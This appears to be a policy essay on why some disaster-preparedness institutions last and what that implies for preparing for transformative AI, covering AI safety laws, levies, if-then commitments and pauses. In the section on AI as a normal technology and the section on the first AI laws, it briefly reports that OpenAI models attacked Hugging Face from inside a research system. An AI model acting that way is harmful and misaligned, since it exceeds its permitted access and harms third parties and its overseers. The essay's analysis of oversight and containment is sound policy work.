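In 2006, when governments feared an H5N1 pandemic, California spent more than $200 million on emergency medical capacity. It bought three mobile hospitals with 200 beds each, 2,400 ventilators and about 50 million respirators. In 2011, facing a deficit of $26 billion, the state stopped paying for their storage and maintenance. The cut saved no more than $5.8 million a year, according to an investigation by the Los Angeles Times and the Center for Investigative Reporting in March 2020. The state gave away the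 ventilators and the hospital equipment and did not replace the respirators when they expired.

With a 1% chance of a severe pandemic each year, spending $5.8 million on upkeep is worthwhile if the equipment would avert a $580 million loss when the pandemic comes. That equals 58 lives at $10 million each. The ventilators might well have saved that many in a large state, although replacing the respirators would have raised the cost. California still had about 21 million of the expired respirators when Covid-19 arrived and handed them out, so that part of the stock had kept some value.

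No levy paid for the equipment, and it had almost no everyday use. Hospitals did not depend on it, so few people had a reason to object when the state gave it up. By the time anyone needed the ventilators, the governor who had cut the funding had left office.

### Mexico's FONDEN

Mexico's disaster fund, FONDEN, is much harder to explain. The government created it in 1996 to rebuild roads, schools, hospitals and other public works after disasters. The budget law required at least 0.4% of federal spending to go to FONDEN and two related funds, and a trust could carry unspent money over to later years. Mexico needed the fund every year because of storms and floods.

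The evidence that FONDEN helped local economies was also unusually good. Towns qualified for help after heavy rain only if it passed a set threshold, so the economists Alejandro del Valle, Alain de Janvry and Elisabeth Sadoulet could compare places just above the threshold with those just below. In a 2020 study, they found that access to the fund raised local economic activity, measured partly by lights at night, by 2% to 4% in the following year.

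That October, Mexico's Congress voted to abolish 109 public trusts, including FONDEN's. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador said the trusts were opaque and corrupt, and the government wanted their money during the pandemic. The complaints had some basis, since auditors had found irregularities in FONDEN's spending and rebuilding was often slow. But Congress could have reformed the fund without closing the trust.

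Mexico still sets aside money for disasters in its annual budget. It also still sponsors catastrophe bonds, which pay the government at investors' expense if an earthquake or hurricane meets conditions agreed in advance. But it can no longer save money in quiet years for use in bad ones. When Hurricane Otis devastated Acapulco in October 2023, the government had to find most of the money for recovery elsewhere in the budget.

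### The pandemic bonds

The World Bank tried similar insurance for pandemics. After the West African Ebola epidemic, it set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, and in 2017 it sold $320 million of bonds and arranged $105 million of related contracts. Donor governments paid most of the high interest that investors received. If an outbreak met set conditions, some or all of the investors' money would go to poor countries.

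The conditions were meant to be objective, so that nobody could delay a payment by arguing about it. For a coronavirus, at least 12 weeks had to pass from the start of the outbreak, and cases had to be growing fast enough. There also had to be at least 250 deaths in countries eligible for World Bank support, including at least 20 in a second country.

An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but the bonds paid nothing because too few people died in any other country. WHO declared Covid-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The data met the bonds' conditions for payment at the end of March, and the payout was confirmed on 17 April, 11 weeks after the declaration. It came to $195.84 million for 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each.

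The facility therefore met the terms of its contracts, but it was nearly useless for stopping an outbreak early, because a trigger based on deaths in several countries can be met only after the disease has spread. The bank dropped plans for a second issue and closed the facility in 2021. Fan and colleagues counted 23 kinds of instrument used to fund health during Covid-19, and still recommended a new one that could pay quickly. In late 2025, the G20's High Level Independent Panel found that the Pandemic Fund, which pays for preparation, still had no counterpart to fund the response to a pandemic.

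### Which features separate the two groups?

Some of the ratings in this table are debatable, especially those for responsibility.

| Arrangement | Income outside the annual budget | Everyday use | Legal duty to report | Clear owner to blame | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDAP | No | Yes | Partly, under its 2017–22 agreement | No | Running since 1986 |
| New Zealand's levy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Running since 1945; fund exhausted after Canterbury |
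| Finland's supply agency | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Running since 1993 |
| Dutch Delta Fund | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Running since 2012 |
| Influenza network | Partly | Yes | Partly | No, many laboratories share the work | Running since 1952 |
| California's mobile hospitals | No | No | No | No | Defunded after five years |
| FONDEN | Partly | Yes | Yes | No, ministries shared control | Trust abolished after about 24 years |
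| Pandemic bonds | Yes, for three years | No | Partly, under the contracts | No, the bank, donors and investors shared control | Paid once and not renewed |

Everyday use best distinguishes the survivors from the failures. All five survivors had it at least in part, while two of the three failures did not. It would help because regular work keeps staff in practice, exposes faults, and creates users who will complain if the work stops.

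A clear owner comes next. Three of the five survivors have one, and none of the failures did. The other two survivors, VDAP and the influenza network, have lasted for decades without one.

Protected income hardly distinguishes the bodies and funds that lasted from those that did not, because FONDEN and the pandemic bonds had some too. It can still matter a great deal, since a levy might have saved California's ventilators, which the state gave up to close a budget gap. But a levy cannot stop a legislature from abolishing a fund, and a large balance may even tempt legislators to do so.

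A duty to report seems to add little by itself. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board existed mainly to report, and its mandate is ending. Reporting probably works better in the Netherlands because the report comes with a budget and a list of projects that parliament can check.

### Were these only the lucky ones?

The five survivors are well known partly because they survived. Other bodies with a levy and plenty of ordinary work may have disappeared so long ago that few people remember them. FONDEN shows how easily a list of current survivors can mislead. The World Bank published an admiring review of it in 2012, and a comparison of disaster funds in 2015 would have listed it among the successes. It has since ended, after lasting about ten years longer than the Delta Fund has so far.

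Eight cases are also very few. If everyday use made no difference to survival, chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to it about 11% of the time. Comparing four features and picking the one that best matches survival makes an accidental pattern even more likely.

Two earlier cases provide a rough check. The US stock of N95 respirators had little everyday use, and the government let it lapse after 2009. Japan's Tokai alarm never sounded, so it had no everyday use either, but the system lasted 39 years because a law required it. With both cases added to the comparison, the probability of so favourable a split arising by chance is about 12%. The Tokai alarm also shows that an arrangement can last for decades without being able to do its job.

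Ordinary work may also be a result of survival, since a body that lasts for other reasons has time to take on more of it. New Zealand's commission began with earthquakes and war damage and added other hazards later, and VDAP grew from five people to about 20 in the decade before 2016. This is less likely to explain the influenza network, which had seasonal influenza to deal with from the start.

A better test would be to list every disaster fund and agency founded in a certain period, including forgotten ones, and track how long each one lasted. Suppose bodies with everyday uses had a 2% chance of closing each year and others had a 5% chance. After 20 years, about 67% of the first group and 36% of the second would remain. Researchers would need roughly 75 bodies, split evenly between the groups, to have a good chance of detecting even that large a difference.

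The comparison leaves out the legal duty to keep a programme running, which saved BRIC, the US grant programme for reducing disaster damage. BRIC's partly protected income didn't stop the administration from ending it, but a court restored it because the law didn't allow the administration to do so. Such a duty can therefore be more useful than a duty to report on a programme, if someone is willing to sue and the legislature doesn't repeal the law.

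## Would designs that worked for natural hazards work for AI?

Some preparation for natural hazards has lasted for decades because rules required it, it was part of everyday work, and someone was clearly responsible for it. Those designs suit a hazard like the Alpine Fault, which has a record of past ruptures and does not change when people prepare for it. Transformative AI has no such record, and people's decisions can speed up or delay its arrival.

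### How AI differs from a fault

Since transformative AI has never arrived, its hazard rate is a matter of judgement. This uncertainty somewhat weakens the case for early preparation. By the earlier formula, with a 3% discount rate and 2% depreciation, a preparation is worth 67% of the loss it would avert if the hazard rate is definitely 10% a year. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, the preparation is worth only 48%.

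The hazard rate also rises with investment, which strengthens the case for starting slow work now. At a constant rate of 5% a year, there is a 22% chance that transformative AI arrives before preparations that take five years are finished. If the rate starts at 5% and doubles every two years, the chance is 49%. A fall in investment would lower the rate and weaken the case for starting now.

With AI, unlike natural hazards, the people who prepare for the hazard may also help create it. Safety research can make AI more useful and so speed up its development, whereas strengthening a hospital doesn't cause earthquakes. This weakens the case for early safety research that also improves AI's capabilities. Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic both develop AI and research its safety, and they lose money if they find that a model is too dangerous to sell, which strengthens the case for training outside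 inspectors early.

Rapid obsolescence is a stronger argument against preparing early. A test for dangerous capabilities may be useless within months, while a strengthened school lasts for decades. The faster a preparation becomes obsolete, the more its value depends on the forecast. If it loses 2% of its usefulness each year, it is worth four times as much at a hazard rate of 10% as at 1%. If it loses half each year, it is worth more than eight times as much. Legal powers usually go out of date more slowly than tests, so they are better suited to early preparation.

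Everyone in a city knows when an earthquake has struck, but transformative AI might arrive over several years while experts argue about whether it has. If it arrives gradually, the case for preparing early is weaker because institutions could learn as they go. But they would have more reason to agree in advance on what evidence would require action, since experts might disagree at the time.

Governments could also slow AI down, which would make lengthy preparations more worthwhile. At a hazard rate of 20% a year, a preparation that takes five years has a 37% chance of being ready in time. If policy halved the rate, the chance would be 61%.

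### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that there will be a sudden break to prepare for. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that people will keep control of AI as they adopt it, as people have with other powerful technologies. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". Before a new capability can change the economy, companies have to build products, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators.

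Narayanan and Kapoor also reject setting policy by multiplying the probability of an AI catastrophe by the harm it would do. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past ones, but estimates of AI risk are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a fair objection to any precise budget, including those in Charles Jones's model. It is weaker against a cheap measure that would be worth its cost at almost any plausible estimate of the risk.

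They favour resilience, which means acting in advance to limit the damage when harm occurs. Many of the measures they propose would help however AI develops, including technical expertise in government, early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They also want wide access to AI, including openly released models, so that power does not become concentrated. They accept that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, and want policymakers to be ready to change course.

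Their later essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, applies the argument to weapons and cyberattacks. Restricting access to the best models may gain only a few months, because openly available models soon catch up. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would make a biological attack harder whether or not the attacker used AI. The essay argues that governments have neglected such measures partly because the measures require new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. These obstacles would remain even if everyone knew when transformative AI would arrive.

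The events of 2026 are mixed evidence for this view. Narayanan and Kapoor expected a badly behaved system to fail in minor tasks, so its developer would shut it down and redesign it before anyone trusted it with important ones. OpenAI did stop its models and rebuild its safeguards after they attacked Hugging Face. But the models attacked from inside a research system, so slow adoption by customers did not protect Hugging Face. General resilience is a sensible start, but it does not give a government the power or skill to shut down a dangerous model.

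### The first AI laws

A building code specifies how much shaking a building must withstand. California's SB 53 instead requires large AI developers to publish their own safety frameworks and follow them. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that no California law sets a safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU duties on general-purpose models |
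|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | Nearly the same | For the most capable models: test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
| Outside check | No compulsory audit | No compulsory audit | The AI Office can demand information and test models |
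| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover |

For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. It requires independent audits, which neither California nor New York does, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

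There is a good argument for starting with disclosure. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey defends it as the right first step for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, which would reduce the risk of locking in a bad rule.

But California may learn about dangerous incidents too late. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The state said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). Most of the law's incident categories involve actual harm, such as death or injury.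 The World Bank's pandemic bonds had a similar fault, because they paid out only after people had died.

Rules for AI also need updating more often than building codes. SB 53 directs California's technology department to recommend changes every year, which Lawfare describes as a way to keep up with new capabilities and research, but the legislature still has to adopt them. Ordinary California laws usually take effect the following January, and the state's register of AI auditors won't start until 2029, Moses notes. The European Commission can move faster on one important point, because the AI Act lets it change the computing threshold for the strictest duties without a new law. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of an earlier California bill, SB 1047, warned that a fixed threshold could come to cover routine models while missing smaller, dangerous ones.

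Congress could also override the state laws before they have much effect. A draft House bill would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Senate negotiators have also proposed overriding them, but would give the federal government power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The Senate version might leave the country better prepared, provided the federal government hired people who could judge which models were unsafe.

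California is considering stronger rules. The proposed Assure Act would put outside safety auditors in major AI companies and cover more companies, as well as the development of models (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). The state's attorney general and a state senator want "speed limits" on AI development (CBS News, 2026, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*). Auditors inside a company could check its work while a model was still in training, much as building inspectors visit a site during construction.

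### Levies and routine testing

A levy on AI developers would have an advantage over New Zealand's levy on homeowners, because it would raise more money as companies invested more and the hazard rate rose. A charge of 0.1% on the roughly $400 billion that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta invested in 2025 would raise about $400 million a year, more than four times the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute.

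An early version of California's SB 1047 would have created a state office for frontier models and let it charge fees to cover its costs. Legislators removed the office before passing the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. New York's Department of Financial Services, which will house the state's new AI office, already covers its costs by charging the banks and insurers it supervises. The European Union charges the largest online platforms up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income for supervision under the Digital Services Act, which is separate from its AI Act.

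An agency that depends on a levy might hesitate to stop the companies that pay it. FONDEN, Mexico's natural-disaster program, had protected income and still lost its trust fund, which suggests that protected income alone would not keep an agency running.

Routine model testing could give AI institutes the kind of everyday work that most of the surviving bodies had. Each new model gives them a reason to keep their staff and update their methods, much as seasonal influenza does for WHO's laboratories. Testers also get to know the company engineers they would have to call in an emergency.

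But an institute could test models every week without ever practising how to contain one. In the pilot study by Mengesha and colleagues, the capabilities needed only in the worst crises all involved containment, such as cutting off computing power. The US volcano team stays ready partly because its ordinary work resembles a crisis on a smaller scale. For AI, the closest equivalent would be investigating minor incidents and rehearsing shutdowns with cloud companies. California misses some of this practice because its reporting threshold is high.

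### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specified action if an AI system reaches a specified level of capability. Developers can make one without predicting when that will happen.

Suppose a company decides that a model would be too dangerous to release with ordinary safeguards if it could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The company designs tests for that ability and runs them as the model improves. It sets a warning level below the point at which the model would be that dangerous, to allow for errors and for progress between tests. If the model reaches the warning level, the company must protect it better against theft and block dangerous requests before releasing it. If those safeguards aren't ready, it must hold the model back or stop training it.

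OpenAI began a pause in August because a model might have reached the company's "Critical" level for cyberattacks, which shows that such a commitment can work. But the company still had to build many of the safeguards in a hurry. If work on a safeguard starts at the warning level and takes six months, but models reach the threshold in three, the safeguard will be three months late.

Thresholds are also open to dispute. Mengesha and colleagues write that they differ substantially between developers, and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. In climate negotiations, disagreement about thresholds has made it harder for countries to act together. Tying the pandemic bonds to death counts avoided such disputes but made them slow to pay out. A trigger for AI has to rely on less certain evidence if it is to take effect before the harm occurs.

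AI companies also have a great deal of discretion. They usually judge their own models and can revise their own policies, whereas public officials declare the alert level at Campi Flegrei. In February 2026, Anthropic changed its policy so that any slowdown would depend on its rivals taking measures that others could verify. Pausing alone might let a less careful rival take the lead, but if every developer adopts that condition, each may wait for the others.

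Joint restraint is fragile even without that condition. If five companies each had a 90% chance of keeping a commitment, independently of the others, the chance that all five would keep it would be only 59%. A government could make the promises more reliable by setting common thresholds, checking the tests and enforcing the response. It would need the staff and legal powers to do this before a model crossed a threshold.

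### Slowing AI down

Some people in the AI industry want governments to go further and control the speed of development. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. These tools for slowing AI down would take time to build, even if nobody had yet decided to use them.

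Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposes a general pause but proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

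Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", the term for companies shaping regulation to serve their own interests. This is a reasonable concern when the head of a leading AI company proposes the rules, because an established company can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than a new rival can. But the required wait would mainly affect frontier companies, including Anthropic. Legislators could reduce the risk of capture by exempting smaller developers and having an independent agency choose the auditors.

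If companies had to build three much stronger models in sequence before reaching transformative AI, the waits would delay it by only six to nine months. That is long enough to add safeguards like those OpenAI built in August, but not to train a new generation of researchers or pass a law like the AI Act.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, recommends a much longer delay in *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). In this scenario, which the group does not present as a forecast, governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. All AI research becomes public, which helps countries enforce the agreement and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

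Ten years would be enough for most of the slow preparations discussed so far. But the agreement may come too late, because some of the plan's authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if there is no slowdown. The plan is also politically doubtful. One reader, Csaba Tóth, objected that it assumes political leaders will come to see AI much as the safety community does, and that a government this worried might take over the AI companies.

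The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a long delay in building superintelligence would itself do great harm. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure diseases and reverse ageing. If it could prevent every death, a ten-year delay would result in about 620 million avoidable deaths. That is an upper limit, since even excellent medicines would take time to develop and distribute.

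*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) considers only the interests of people alive today. They have an average of 40 years left, and Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400. Launching it immediately would therefore increase their life expectancy if the chance that it killed everyone was below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

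Waiting may still be better than launching immediately, because safety research can reduce the risk. In Bostrom's basic model, the best delay in years is:

*t* = ln(*p*(*m*₀ + *k*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)) / *k*

Here *p* is the initial risk, *k* is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately. The formula gives these results:

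| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay if the initial risk is 20% | Best delay if the initial risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

In this model, a delay of about a decade makes sense only if the risk is high and safety research reduces it at a moderate pace. If the research is very slow, waiting causes more deaths than it prevents, and if it is very fast, a short delay is enough.

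The results depend heavily on leaving out future generations. Bostrom acknowledges that counting them could justify very long delays if delay reduced the risk of extinction. The model also treats the initial risk and the pace of research as known, although experts disagree widely about both.

Bostrom's argument about when to pause is more useful for planning. He argues that researchers will probably make the fastest progress on safety once they can study a system that is ready to deploy, so a pause of months or a few years at that stage would achieve more than the same pause earlier. His strategy, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach that stage quickly and then proceed slowly.

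A pause could also backfire. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered, as with a false alarm. Development could move to less careful countries or secret military projects. Computing power and algorithms could keep improving in the meantime, making progress more sudden when the pause ended.

A late pause avoids some of these problems but leaves less room for error. Officials would have to recognise the right moment within weeks, while companies were competing to launch. The officials would also need access to unreleased models and the legal power to stop deployment, and SB 53 gives California neither.
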